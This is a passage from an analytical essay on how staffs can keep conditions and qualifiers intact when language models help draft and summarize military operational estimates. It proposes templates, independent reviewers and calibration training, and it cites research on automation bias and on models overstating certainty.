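A template can require the information in the rewritten passage. For each critical condition, the model would have to fill in the latest evidence and its date, the first sign of failure, the alternative, and the time by which the commander must choose it. This is a proposal, and it would take little effort to try.

Because models will fill in any blank, a template can lead them to write stock caveats such as "assumes conditions remain favorable". Reviewers should cut any caveat that would fit a different plan unchanged. MA-Bench's instructions required models to separate assumptions from facts, and the models still made mistakes, so someone has to check what the entries say as well as whether they are there.

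A second reviewer needs the source packet, because one who sees only the draft may do no better than the participants in the multiple-choice tests by Steyvers and colleagues. Those participants had only the model's explanation to help them, and they chose its answer 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

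Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend audits of the reasoning behind command decisions and *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately argue against a plan. There is indirect evidence that institutions can restrain overconfidence. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident, and suggests that their organization's procedures may have overcorrected a natural bias.

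Reviewers may become careless as models improve. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A headquarters could counter this by planting an overstated fact in some training drafts and recording how often reviewers catch it.

Training the readers themselves takes little time. Friedman randomly chose some officials to spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is a worthwhile gain for two minutes, but 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" every time. About 91 percent of the improvement came from officials becoming less certain, which suggests that the training did little to help them tell true statements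 from false ones. They took only one survey, so it isn't clear whether the effect lasts.

### Keeping the qualifiers in the next summary

The next headquarters up may shorten the rewritten passage to "COA 1 recommended: 2,000 out by sea in 72 hours". This summarizes the first sentence fairly but removes everything the rewrite added. Language models make this more likely. Belem and colleagues found that they tend to raise the certainty of text they paraphrase or simplify, and that the changes can accumulate.

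Small chances of losing a condition add up quickly. If each of the three conditions has an 80 percent chance of surviving each summary, independently of the others, the probability that all three survive is $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ after one summary and $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$ after two. Real summaries probably drop the conditions together, because they are in the same sentence.

The staff who write the estimate can reduce the damage by writing the short version themselves: "Recommend COA 1 if port and road stay open; otherwise airfield, by hour 30." The condition is part of the recommendation, so cutting it takes a deliberate edit. The next headquarters should copy this line word for word and keep a link to the packet. To test the wording, the staff can have a model summarize the full passage 20 times and count how often the summaries keep each condition, the branch and the deadline. Both steps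 are proposals.

Readers can also misunderstand a qualifier that reaches them intact. The Joint Chiefs of Staff used the word "fair" in assessing the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. Friedman (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, cites an account by Peter Wyden in which General Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. Gray believed that the misreading of "fair" was among the key misunderstandings of the project.
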